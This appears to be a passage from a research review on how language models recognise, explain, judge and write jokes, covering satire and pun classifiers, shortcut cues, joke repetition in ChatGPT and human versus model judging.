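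Peyrard and colleagues also had labels for the kind of contrast behind the joke in 254 pairs. Where the funny version was obscene and the serious one was not, as in "Tiger Woods announces return to {sex, golf}", the fine-tuned BERT model picked the funny version 99 per cent of the time. When it saw such headlines singly, its accuracy was 58 per cent. A model can do very well on these pairs by always choosing the ruder headline, so a high score even on minimal pairs can come from a simple rule. For absurd responses, accuracy was 91 per cent on pairs and 70 per cent on single headlines, which suggests that the single-headline model had learned more about absurdity than about rudeness.

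### The attention head that marks the funny word

BERT processes a text in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. For each word i, a head calculates weights a_ij for all the words j in the text. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on the weighted sum

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

where v_j is a list of numbers calculated from word j. A large a_ij means that the head draws mostly on word j.

In the BERT model fine-tuned on single headlines, one of the 144 attention heads gave much of its weight to the word that a player had changed to remove the joke. Peyrard and colleagues tested this head on headlines with exactly one changed word. The word it weighted most was the changed one in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a random word, 12 per cent for the last word and 10 per cent for the word to which GPT-2 gave the lowest probability. For example, it gave the most weight to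 the changed word, presumably "boring", in "Lutheran minister arrested on charges of boring young children".

The training labels only marked whole headlines as funny or serious, so the model had no direct information about which words mattered. The head gave little weight to the replacement word in the serious version, so it was not just responding to a position in the sentence. It did respond partly to surprise, because when the researchers replaced the funny word with a random one, the head gave the random word 60 per cent as much weight as the funny one.

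Attention weights show which words a head draws on, but not whether the final answer depends on them. The numbers v_j may be small, or later layers may make little use of what the head passes on. Jain and Wallace warned in 2019 that attention patterns do not directly explain a model's decisions. Peyrard and colleagues cite this warning and follow advice from Wiegreffe and Pinter by comparing the model with BERT before fine-tuning, which has no such head. The comparison shows that fine-tuning produced the pattern, but not that the model needs it. No such head appeared in RoBERTa, which was just as accurate on single headlines.

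An experiment with hidden words gives more direct evidence. Hiding the funny word changed the model's answer for 24 per cent of the funny headlines, while hiding another word changed it for 13 per cent. In serious headlines, the choice of hidden word made no significant difference. The model evidently used the funny word, but for most funny headlines its answer stayed the same without it. The model had already mislabelled some of those headlines, and for the rest it must have relied on other words as well, perhaps on the subjects and tone typical of *The Onion*. The researchers could have learned more by switching the head off and measuring accuracy again, but they do not report doing so.

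### Editing by language model

Human players are slow, so Horvitz and colleagues had language models edit the humour out of *Onion* headlines. They then trained humour classifiers on the same kind of funny headlines, varying the serious ones between classifiers, and tested them on 750 headlines from the human game. This is close to an experiment that the transfer studies lack, one that keeps the jokes the same and changes only the non-jokes.

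A fine-tuned Mistral-7B model reached 66.3 per cent on the test when its serious training examples were unrelated news headlines, and 80.3 per cent when they were the players' edits. RoBERTa rose from 64.1 to 72.7 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from the players' editing habits, because the same game supplied the test data. But edits by GPT-4, which had not taken part in the game, also worked better than news headlines, at 76.5 per cent for Mistral and 69.9 for RoBERTa. The classifiers apparently learned more about what makes a headline funny when they could no longer use news style to tell serious headlines from jokes.

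Mistral's 80.3 per cent is also far above the 65 per cent that Peyrard and colleagues reported for single headlines. The test sets are different, and Mistral's pre-training data may have included some of the *Onion* headlines, but the model's greater size and newer training probably helped too.

Ten American students took 49 per cent of GPT-4's edited headlines for real news, compared with 33 per cent of the players' versions, though GPT-4 changed more words (3.8 on average, against 2.9). The students rated 21 per cent of the players' versions slightly funny, so some of the errors on this corpus may be due to the edits and not the classifiers.

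Horvitz and colleagues then applied the method to tweets that mix English and Hindi. A classifier trained on an existing collection correctly labelled 80.3 per cent of the humorous tweets, but only 22.6 per cent of 97 tweets from which GPT-4 had removed the humour. It therefore called 77.4 per cent of the altered tweets humorous, almost as many as the real ones, for a separation of about 3 points. (The real and altered tweets in this comparison were not matched pairs.)

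The researchers also trained a version of the classifier in which half of the non-humorous examples were GPT-4's edits. Its accuracy on the altered tweets rose to 57.7 per cent and its accuracy on the humorous ones fell to 68.4 per cent, so separation rose to about 26 points. The classifier therefore hadn't just become less likely to call any tweet humorous. But GPT-4 had written both the training and the test edits, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

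### A classifier fine-tuned on puns

Puns make cleaner minimal pairs than satire because it is easier to check that an edit has removed the joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on puns. The model did very well on PunEval, their cleaned version of the standard pun collection, but badly on two sets of closely matched puns and non-puns.

The first of these sets was new and contains 128 puns taken from websites, recalled from memory or invented by the researchers. Mistral rewrote each pun, and a person checked the altered version. In one pun, a buffalo says "Bison" to his son, and in the altered version he asks his son a question instead. The second set has 632 puns from an existing collection called JOKER, each with a version that changes or omits one word to remove the pun.

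The researchers had split PunEval so that no pun word in the training part appeared in the test part, so RoBERTa had not simply memorised which words make puns. They also plotted the model's internal representations of the texts. PunEval's puns and non-puns were already fairly well separated before fine-tuning, and some of the clusters matched formulas such as "Old … never die, they just …". In the two matched sets, puns and non-puns were mixed together. Some of PunEval's non-puns seem to be proverbs, such as "Better go about than fall into the ditch", so the fine-tuned model probably had several easy ways to tell the two classes apart.

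Large models given only a prompt did much better on the matched sets. GPT-4o, with its best prompt for each set, had an F1 of 86.9 on the first and 83.3 on the second, compared with 64.0 and 65.7 for RoBERTa. On PunEval, GPT-4o scored 93.0 and RoBERTa 92.5, so an ordinary in-distribution test would have made them look about equally good at recognising puns.

The paper gives only F1 scores for RoBERTa, so how well it separates puns from non-puns can't be calculated. RoBERTa's scores are close to those of a program that calls everything a pun, but a model that missed many puns and wrongly accepted fewer non-puns could have the same F1. Zangari and Marcuzzo ran two further tests with seven prompted models but report no RoBERTa results for them. Those tests examine what large models learn in general training and don't directly measure the effect of fine-tuning on a humour dataset.

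### Formulas without puns

For the first test, the researchers assembled 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of the six stock patterns from their audit of PunEval. One pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." In the non-pun, the comedian's life became chaotic. GPT-4o wrote the non-puns and some of the puns, and people checked the results.

Each model's precision was 14.8 to 20.9 percentage points lower than on PunEval, while recall was slightly or considerably higher. Precision depends partly on the share of puns, which was 58 per cent in PunEval and 50 per cent here, so the error rate on non-puns is a clearer comparison. GPT-4o mistook about 2 per cent of PunEval's non-puns for puns, and about 25 per cent of the non-puns that followed a formula. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, the rate rose from about 23 to about 45 per cent. These error rates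 are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

The formulas clearly influenced the models' answers, but they were not the only influence. Every text contained a formula, yet GPT-4o classified 88 per cent of the puns and about 25 per cent of the non-puns as puns. It may have had an advantage, since it had generated many of the texts.

The patterns "Old … never die", "I used to … but" and "Doctor, Doctor" produced many false positives. Sentences with the name Tom did not consistently mislead the models, even though nearly all such sentences in PunEval are puns. A strong cue in one dataset is therefore not necessarily a cue for a model that learned from other data.

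### One pun, four substitutions

In the second test, the researchers replaced the word that carries the pun. One of their examples is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", in which "dragon" sounds like "drag on". The fairy tales support the creature, and the word "long" supports the idea of dragging on. Each of four substitutions breaks the pun in a different way:

- **"Wyvern"** is another mythical creature, so it still suits fairy tales, but it doesn't sound like "drag on".
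- **"Prolong"** keeps roughly the meaning of "drag on" but removes the creature.
- **"Brag gone"** sounds similar to the original but has neither of its meanings.
- **"Tick"** has neither the sound nor the meaning.

The researchers did this for 200 puns. The table shows the percentage of right answers three of the models gave, each with the prompt that had worked best for it in earlier tests. The figures cover all 200 puns, and the words from the dragon example only illustrate each type.

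| Version | Right answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("dragon") | pun | 92.8 | 90.5 | 99.8 |
| Synonym of the written word ("wyvern") | no pun | 37.3 | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Synonym of the hidden word ("prolong") | no pun | 58.7 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Similar sound ("brag gone") | no pun | 32.5 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Random word ("tick") | no pun | 57.5 | 49.2 | 41.8 |

All three models recognised nearly all the real puns but also accepted many of the altered ones. The altered sentences misled the models because they resembled jokes. The models did not simply tend to answer "pun", since GPT-4o was right about 99 of 100 unrelated sentences. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may have responded to the word that would have made the pun work instead of the one that was there. One model explained "wyvern" as a play on "wizen", which doesn't sound like "wyvern"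 or fit the context.

The similar-sounding substitutions produced the worst scores but are the least convincing evidence. Many ordinary puns depend on an imperfect match in sound, so a generous reader could still hear "drag on" in "brag gone", or "stock answer" in the researchers' other example, a man's "stork answer" about investment. A random word doesn't suggest the original in this way, so it is harder to excuse GPT-4o for accepting about 42 per cent of the sentences with random substitutions.

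Even so, GPT-4o was clearly sensitive to the missing pun, with a separation of about 50 points for random words and 25 for similar sounds. DeepSeek-R1's separation for similar sounds was only 10 points, so its almost perfect recognition of real puns is weak evidence of how well it checks whether a sentence contains one.

Zangari and Marcuzzo list several limitations. Language experts did not comprehensively validate the new datasets, and some altered sentences may be accidental puns. They had asked annotators about accidental puns but dropped the question because the answers were too inconsistent. The models may also have already seen many of the original puns. That could make the altered versions harder, since a model that remembers the original might supply the missing word from memory. Such an error would come more from remembering particular jokes than from relying on a formula.

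### Asking for the words behind the pun

The models did better when they had to name the two words or meanings that made the pun. With a prompt that gave a definition and six examples, GPT-4o correctly rejected 12.5 per cent of the puns altered with a similar-sounding word and 26.2 per cent of those altered with a random word. When the prompt also asked for the two words, these figures rose to 32.5 and 57.5 per cent. The share of real puns that GPT-4o accepted fell only from 97.2 to 92.8 per cent, so it got better at telling real puns from both kinds of altered ones.

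The same request lowered GPT-4o's F1 on PunEval from 92.8 to 87.3, because the model missed more puns. Someone who tested the two prompts only on that standard collection would have chosen the one that made the model easier to fool. Having to name the words didn't help every model with the altered puns. Mistral 3, the smallest of the seven, did worse.

Five native English speakers examined the words that GPT-4o gave for 80 altered puns it had accepted. In 66, at least one of the meanings it relied on had no support in the sentence. In 50, it had paired words that were not similar enough in sound or spelling. It gave a word a meaning that the word doesn't have in only nine cases. GPT-4o therefore mostly gave words their correct meanings, but accepted sentences in which those words didn't work together.

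### Puns that the models had not seen

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) wrote 350 puns for *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, so that models would be less likely to have memorised them. Every pun is a question like the one in the title, whose answer is "dogma". The answer always begins with the name of the thing in the question but is otherwise unrelated to it. The researchers searched the web for each pun and discarded 20 that already existed.

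The researchers made two altered versions of each pun, one replacing the subject with a similar word (such as "pet" for "cat") and the other with an unrelated word (such as "bus"). The models had to say whether they understood the joke and explain it. In a separate task, the models were given only the joke's question and had to supply the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from some of the models and from a group of 60 people.

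| | Real puns explained | Altered puns rejected | Answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70.0 | 29.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 14.9 | 47.7 | 22.4 |
| People | 87.9 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

The model that explained the most real puns, o3-mini, rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the altered ones. It explained "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer" as a pun, although "cartographer" begins with "car", not "van". The small model Phi-3.5 rejected the most altered puns but could explain hardly any real ones, so its rejections are not a sign of understanding either. Only the people did well on both. The models' memory of old jokes therefore can't be the only reason for their poor scores on altered puns.

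o3-mini supplied answers to this kind of pun more accurately than the people did, which required finding a word that began with the subject and had the right meaning. But it didn't apply that rule when judging someone else's answer. The prompts may explain some of this. The models saw five examples before they supplied answers but none before they judged the puns, so the second prompt didn't show them what kind of joke to expect. A question with the familiar opening "What do you call" and an answer that fits its meaning may have seemed close enough.

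### Newer models and captioned pictures

These results come from models from 2024 and early 2025. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on puns that combine a picture with a caption. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". In an altered version, the fruits are apples, and the caption no longer has a word that sounds like "pair". The researchers generated 445 puns with GPT-4o and an image generator, and had people check them. They also made 890 altered versions, replacing the pun word with either a plain description or an unrelated object.

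The table gives results for puns on words that sound the same. The models either only had to say whether an item was a pun, or also had to explain it and name its parts. The last column is the separation in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Puns accepted | Altered puns accepted | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | answer only | 93.3% | 62.1% | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | explain | 79.4% | 9.0% | 70.4 |
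| Gemini 3 Pro | answer only | 97.9% | 73.2% | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | explain | 96.9% | 31.4% | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | answer only | 97.4% | 86.6% | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | explain | 96.9% | 64.7% | 32.2 |

The newer models still accepted most altered puns when they only had to answer, but all three did much better when they had to explain. Naming only the two words helped GPT-5.1 a great deal, made little difference to Gemini and made Claude accept even more altered puns. People may err in the opposite direction. In *Words at Play* (2026), a benchmark of spoken puns, human evaluators tended to classify utterances as non-puns.

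The models may accept altered puns because they tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking whether each item was a pun and then whether it was not a pun. The second wording reduced the share of altered puns that GPT-5.1 accepted from 62 to 42 per cent, so this tendency explains some of its errors but not most of them. LLaVA, an older open model, accepted 97 per cent of the real puns with the first wording and 5 per cent with the second, so the tendency explains almost all of its answers.

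The researchers also fine-tuned some open models on a mixture of puns and altered puns. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 94 per cent of the real puns and 79 per cent of the altered ones when it had to explain them. Afterwards it accepted 73 and 5 per cent, which widened the gap between the two rates from 15 to 68 points. Fine-tuning on the right contrasts can evidently make a model much more sensitive to whether a pun is present. But the training and test examples seem to have been made the same way, so the model may also have learned to recognise the two kinds of substitution the researchers used.

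## Human judges and repetition in the jokes that models write

A model may be good at recognising jokes but poor at writing them. Written jokes also show how many different jokes a model can produce, which labels can't. Researchers need a lot of output from the same model to measure this, because a single joke doesn't show whether the model can write one or thousands. They also need people to judge whether the jokes are good.

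### A stock of 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke roughly a thousand times between January and March 2023. They used ten wordings of the request and started a new conversation each time. About 90 per cent of the 1,008 jokes were versions of the same 25. The most common, which came up 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award because he was outstanding in his field.

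The amount of repetition depends on what counts as the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and ignoring opening remarks such as "How about this one" and small differences in layout reduced these to 128. Jentzsch and Kersting then grouped jokes that made the same pun in different words, such as those about a bicycle that fell over, or couldn't stand up, because it was "two-tired". A program that looked only for identical texts would have greatly overestimated the variety.

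A measure of variety should also reflect how often each joke comes up. One option, which ecologists use for species, is the inverse of the chance that two randomly chosen responses contain the same joke:

D = 1 / Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of responses that contain joke i. If a model told 25 jokes equally often, D would be 25. ChatGPT's four most common jokes made up half of its responses, and the published counts give a D between 11 and 14.

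Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 jokes on the web in the same wording, so ChatGPT had not invented them. ChatGPT told some of the jokes more than 100 times and others fewer than 20. This counts against their earlier suspicion that its developers had given it a fixed list, because a program that picked at random from a list would tell each joke about equally often.

About half of the 99 responses that didn't match the stock jokes exactly were altered versions of them. In one, a man puts his money in the blender to make time fly. This combines a joke about money in a freezer (cold hard cash) with one about a watch in a blender, and the result makes no sense. ChatGPT's jokes were sometimes better when the request named a topic. A request about physics students produced a joke in which one broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry.

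### Why the same joke comes back

Memorisation explains where the 25 jokes came from, but not why there were so few. The web contains many thousands of jokes, and ChatGPT's training data presumably included a lot of them.

The way a model chooses its words can narrow the selection. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the output favours likely words. If it applied to whole jokes, a joke with probability p_i would come up in proportion to

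p_i^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that the scarecrow joke is ten times as likely as some obscure joke. At a temperature of 1, the model tells it ten times as often, and at 0.5, a hundred times as often. ChatGPT had no official programming interface at the time, so Jentzsch and Kersting used the public web service, where they couldn't vary this setting.

Preference training can have a similar effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give responses that human raters preferred. This kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, and in the ideal case the new probability of a joke is

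p_new(i) ∝ p_old(i) · e^(r_i/β)

where r_i is the joke's rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a joke rated just 0.3 points higher than another becomes about 20 times as common relative to it. If raters slightly prefer clean, familiar puns, those puns can crowd out nearly everything else. The raters would not notice, because they judge responses to one request at a time.

Researchers could separate these causes by sampling from the same model before and after preference training, at the same temperature. Outsiders couldn't do this with ChatGPT. But BART, which wrote the scientific titles that kept beginning with "Don't", had no preference training on humour, so a model can become repetitive without such training.

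### Satirical headlines from models trained on humour

ChatGPT had no special training on jokes. Some earlier evidence on the effect of such training comes from 2020, when two groups trained models to write funny headlines and had people judge the headlines.

Horvitz, Do and Littman (2020), in *Context-Driven Satirical Headline Generation*, collected about 15,000 headlines from *The Onion* and paired each with news reports and encyclopedia passages about the people and places in the story. They fine-tuned BERTSum, a model for summarising news, to generate the satirical headline from this background text. For comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the satirical headlines alone and another on real news headlines. Three crowd workers judged each headline, with 750 headlines from each source, and the table shows the percentage that a majority accepted. BERTSum's figures are for its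 funniest version.

| Source | Coherent | Sounds like *The Onion* | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Onion* | 99.5 | 86.6 | 38.2 |
| BERTSum, with background text | 88.4 | 58.8 | 9.4 |
| GPT-2 trained on satire | 86.5 | 57.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-2 trained on real news | 89.2 | 36.9 | 2.4 |

The two GPT-2 models make the best comparison because they differ only in their training headlines. Training on satire closed 42 per cent of the gap between the news model and *The Onion* in style, but only 13 per cent of the gap in funniness. The satire model had evidently learned *The Onion*'s style much better than its humour. It had still learned something about humour, since workers rated its headlines funny almost three times as often as the news model's. The workers had to mark incoherent headlines as not funny, so this gain did not come from amusing nonsense.

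The BERTSum models also used stock forms. They wrote about an "area man", a phrase that *The Onion* uses for ordinary people, and reported what a "study finds" when the background text mentioned no study. Sometimes the form suited the joke, as in "study finds americans should be more obese by now", where an absurd opinion replaces the finding. Horvitz and colleagues observed that the version that the judges scored as funniest produced more standardised headlines that depended less on the background text.

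The researchers submitted some of the headlines to their university's satirical newspaper, which accepted two. Its writers rated "U.S. Asks Pugs If they Can Do Anything" at least as high as 73 per cent of their own submissions. The researchers chose which headlines to submit, so these results reflect the quality of the best headlines rather than typical ones.

Weller, Fulda and Seppi (2020), in *Can Humor Prediction Datasets be used for Humor Generation?*, trained a small model to make real headlines funny by changing a word or phrase. They did not start from a pre-trained model, so anything it learned about humour came from their 9,000 training headlines. Crowd workers compared its edits with human ones and preferred the model's in 24 of 50 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 62 per cent. The human edits also set a low standard, because the dataset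 included unsuccessful attempts.

The model's edits also beat random replacements by 36 to 14. Weller and colleagues conclude that the model had learned more than how to surprise people. But the random replacements could be almost unreadable, as in "How Ides Hemophiliac reported the last national military parade in 1991". In the same headline, the model changed "reported" to "choreographed", which is funnier but also much better English. A fairer test would compare the model's edits with random ones that read equally well.

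### Learning the taste of one crowd

Later studies had far more human judgements to work with. *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption each week, readers send in thousands of captions, and visitors to a website rate them. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the contest into a set of tests for language models, including one in which the model must choose the funnier of two captions.

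In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o for this task on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. In the easier pairs, one caption came from the crowd's top ten and the other from around 1,000th place. In the harder pairs, the captions came from around 30th and 300th place. Five experts, including cartoonists and editors, judged 50 pairs at each level. The table shows how often each choice agreed with the crowd's ranking.

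| | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the average expert but worse than the best one, Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. According to one table caption in the paper, the model beat Mankoff too, but this is inconsistent with the reported results. The experts saw the cartoons, whereas the model worked from written descriptions.

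Most of the gain seems to come from matching the crowd's preferences more closely. O1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote explanations of the captions, which were given to both versions of GPT-4o in the table. A humour expert judged that more than 85 per cent of these explanations captured the joke. The prompted version therefore usually had a good explanation of the joke, but it still often failed to pick the caption people had preferred. Fine-tuning without the explanations raised accuracy to 79.4 per cent, and including them added only three points.

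The scores also measured agreement with the crowd, which isn't the same as good judgement. The experts chose the captions they found funnier, while the model had trained on thousands of the crowd's choices. An expert with excellent taste would score badly if that taste differed from the crowd's.

Zhou and colleagues tried to get a similar effect without training by telling models to answer as a particular person, such as a sociologist or Mankoff. The best of nine instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5 to 76.5 per cent on 200 pairs. A gain of that size on so few pairs could easily be chance, especially because they had nine results to choose from.

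The test cartoons were new to the model, so it had not just memorised which captions won. But the same crowd had rated the training and test captions, and the model was not tested on a second audience's ratings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other kinds of humour. The model may have learned that New Yorker readers like dry understatement, or perhaps that good captions tend to be a certain length. Researchers could test the first possibility with captions ranked by another audience, and the second by hiding the cartoon descriptions.

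### Explaining the joke

Another way to separate understanding from taste is to score only explanations of jokes. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, a set of about 300 captioned cartoons, each with one to three facts that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a speaker at a podium in a forest says, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation must mention the insult to politicians and the two meanings of "weasel".

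None of the models had special training on humour. The best, OpenAI's o3, included 87.5 per cent of the required facts in its explanations of jokes, and several others reached about 80. On a harder subset, no model exceeded 60 per cent. Models given extra training in reasoning only on subjects such as mathematics and programming did better than their base versions. A model can therefore get better at explaining jokes without seeing more of them, so a stock of joke formulas is unlikely to explain these scores.

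GPT-4o did the grading, but people checked 300 of its decisions and agreed with 92 per cent. It accepted about 15 per cent of the inadequate explanations and rejected about 7 per cent of the adequate ones. Narad and colleagues conclude that their scores are an upper limit. By their own figures, this holds only for weaker results. If t is the true share of adequate explanations, the expected score is

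score = 0.935t + 0.148(1 − t)

This is above t when t is less than about 0.69 and below it otherwise, because a good model gives few inadequate explanations for the grader to accept. If the grader has the same error rates on o3's explanations, o3's true score would be about 92 per cent, and a score of 60 on the harder subset would fall to about 57.

These results suggest that failing to understand the jokes was not the main reason the models had trouble ranking captions. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, o1, the predecessor of o3, agreed with the crowd on only 69 per cent of the easier pairs. But the two studies used different captions, and HumorBench took its contest captions only from the finalists. HumorBench therefore shows that models can often explain a good joke, but it does not show whether they can recognise a bad one, which was their main difficulty with the altered puns.

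### Models that agree with one another

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested the preferences of newer models with Cards Against Humanity, the game that Ofer and Shahaf studied. They took 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with ten cards to choose from, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning any of the models. Each model received every round twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

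The five models picked the player's card 13 to 18 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 10 per cent, and always choosing the card with the best record among players would score 19.1 per cent. The second method ignores the prompt but still beats all five models, presumably because it uses information about this audience that the models lacked.

The models agreed with one another in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, more often than they agreed with the players. Much of this agreement came from habits simpler than a shared sense of humour. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions 31 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the players. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than the players did. Fettach and colleagues also tried to predict the models' choices from the cards' topics and positions alone. They were right in 34 to 36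 per cent of rounds for Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, 24 per cent for Claude and 17 per cent for GPT.

A card's position affected every model's choice, although it has nothing to do with the joke. DeepSeek strongly favoured the third card and Grok the last. When only the order of the cards changed, the models switched to a different card in 37 to 50 per cent of rounds. Some of these switches may have been between cards that were about equally funny.

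It is harder to say how bad 13 to 18 per cent is, because only one player judged each round. Let q_k be the share of players who would pick card k. The chance that two players agree is then Σ q_k². This can't be more than the largest q_k, which is the success rate of a perfect predictor. The best predictor in the study, trained on players' choices, was right 19.8 per cent of the time. If that is close to the limit, two players would agree in at most about a fifth of rounds, and the models would match a typical player's choice nearly as often as another player would. If a much better predictor is possible, the models may be missing a lot. Having several people judge each round would settle this.

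Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models matched the taste of some groups of players better than others, grouping them by gender, politics and country, among other things. They found no clear differences, but they had this information for only some of the 824 players they could identify.

### When a model is the judge

If models share tastes that people don't have, a model that judges jokes may rank highly some that people don't find funny. This matters for *HumorGen*, whose fine-tuned models did well on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5, first wrote 24 jokes in six comic styles for each of 1,200 prompts. Llama 3.3 then compared the jokes, and the ten highest-ranked for each prompt became training data for a smaller Qwen model.

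Llama 3.3 was also the main judge of the finished model. The small model may therefore have learned what Llama tends to choose, which may differ from what people find funny. A second judge, Qwen 2.5, gave a similar ranking, but it isn't fully independent because the small model belongs to the same family and a Qwen model had written about 45 per cent of its training jokes.

Three people judged 60 pairs of jokes to check Llama's choices. All three apparently chose the same joke in only 31.7 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Llama matched the majority in 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3 per cent). If every pair had a majority choice, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. The jokes in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so Llama may be more reliable when one joke is clearly worse. But the check is too small to support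 the claim that Llama's choices were well above chance.

The project also tested preference tuning, using 6,000 pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes. Llama gave the tuned model a rating of 1,124, compared with 1,128 before tuning, and Qwen gave it 1,138, compared with 1,132. Neither difference is significant. The original training data already consisted of jokes that Llama preferred, so tuning on the same preferences again may have added little.

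Another experiment fine-tuned the model further on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. These ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that system i beats system j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

By this formula, the new version would win only about 8 per cent of comparisons with the old one. *HumorGen* attributes the drop to the difference between written jokes and stand-up, which depends on live delivery. But the judge had selected the earlier training jokes but not Eli's, so the new version's jokes may also match the judge's preferences less closely. Human readers would be needed to measure how much worse the jokes were.

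Fine-tuning on jokes did not guarantee a good rank either. *SLPGFJWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Abbas and Abdul Rauf, 2026) describes a system trained on jokes from both models and people. Abbas's fine-tuned model came 12th of 15 in *HumorGen*'s main ranking.

Ajayi and Mitra followed *HumorGen* with *HumorRank* (2026), which studied the judges more closely. Some model judges favoured longer jokes or jokes from their own model family. Others declared too many ties or gave nearly every joke a similar score. Ajayi and Mitra excluded the worst judging arrangements, swapped the order of the jokes, and had the judge name features such as wordplay and a weak punchline when choosing a winner. Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine models, so it did not obviously favour them.

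Ajayi and Mitra's tournament had 25,200 comparisons. The fine-tuned HumorGen model came third on one set of prompts and fourth on the other, while GPT-5 came first on both. Three people also rated 90 pairs of jokes as a check on the two model judges, Llama and Qwen. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two judges. Alpha was 0.42 among the people and 0.43 with Llama included, so Llama agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with each other. Llama and Qwen agreed more closely with each other, at 0.51, and may share the same biases. The stable rankings across the two judges are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

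### A contest with human voters

Human votes decided the results of *MWAHAHA*, the first task on writing humour in SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions. Its January 2026 evaluation included jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, as well as English captions for short animations. Anyone on the internet could vote on which of two jokes was funnier, and the organisers also paid annotators to vote. The organisers combined the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings.

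Each joke had to respond to a news headline or include particular words, which makes it much harder for a system to reuse a memorized joke. A system can still put new words into an old formula. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about machine learning, it wrote one in which an algorithm crossed the road to get to the other side of the training data.

Tikhonov and Ivanov won the English and Chinese contests and came second in Spanish. They did not fine-tune the models that wrote the jokes. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced 50 candidates for each prompt by listing associations and then combining them. The researchers removed near-duplicates and chose one joke using the version of their regression on 17 features of humour that was trained on Humor Arena.

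The contest was a rare test on a second audience, because its voters were not the people whose preferences had trained the system. It also tested the system in other languages, with the same 17 features used for Spanish and Chinese. But the result doesn't show how much the regression contributed, because strong models wrote the candidates and a random choice among the candidates might have done nearly as well. The lead was also modest, since the English entry's rating of 1,041 implies that it would win about 56 per cent of votes against a system rated 1,000.

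The regression clearly outperformed an ordinary model judge in the researchers' own tests. When they asked a language model which of two jokes was better, its choice matched people's 32 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, whereas the regression reached at least 64 per cent on the audience it was trained on. Strangely, the model did worse than a coin toss on all three datasets. It may sometimes have given no answer, or its preferences may have been nearly the opposite of people's. Either way, these figures are another reason to prefer human votes to model scores.

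Human voters see only two jokes at a time, so they can miss repetition across prompts. Tikhonov and Ivanov removed duplicates among the candidates for a single prompt, but a system could use the same structure for hundreds of different headlines without losing votes. In a study of comic insults in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* (2026), the model imitated the style of human comedians by repeating particular phrases, but people rated its insults no differently from human ones and had trouble telling which were which. To measure repetition as well as quality, researchers could show each judge 20 jokes by the same system and ask for a rating after each one. If the ratings fell faster for the model than for a human writer, the judges would have begun to notice the formula.

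## Experiments in which the misleading cue is planted

Researchers who study real jokes usually have to guess which cue a model relies on. A title that opens with "Don't" may also be shorter or more emphatic, and nobody knows exactly how closely each of these features follows the label. Some researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what it is, how often it agrees with the label, and which examples distinguish it from the concept.

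### A cue that is right 98 per cent of the time

In an invented example, researchers start with 5,000 training texts, half of them jokes, and add the word "today" to 98 per cent of the jokes and 2 per cent of the serious texts. The presence or absence of this cue then matches the label in 4,900 texts. The other 100 are 50 jokes without the word and 50 serious texts with it.

A model that only checks for the word "today" will score 98 per cent on new texts made in the same way. It will score 50 per cent on a test in which half of the jokes and half of the serious texts contain the word. A perfect joke detector would score 100 per cent on both tests.

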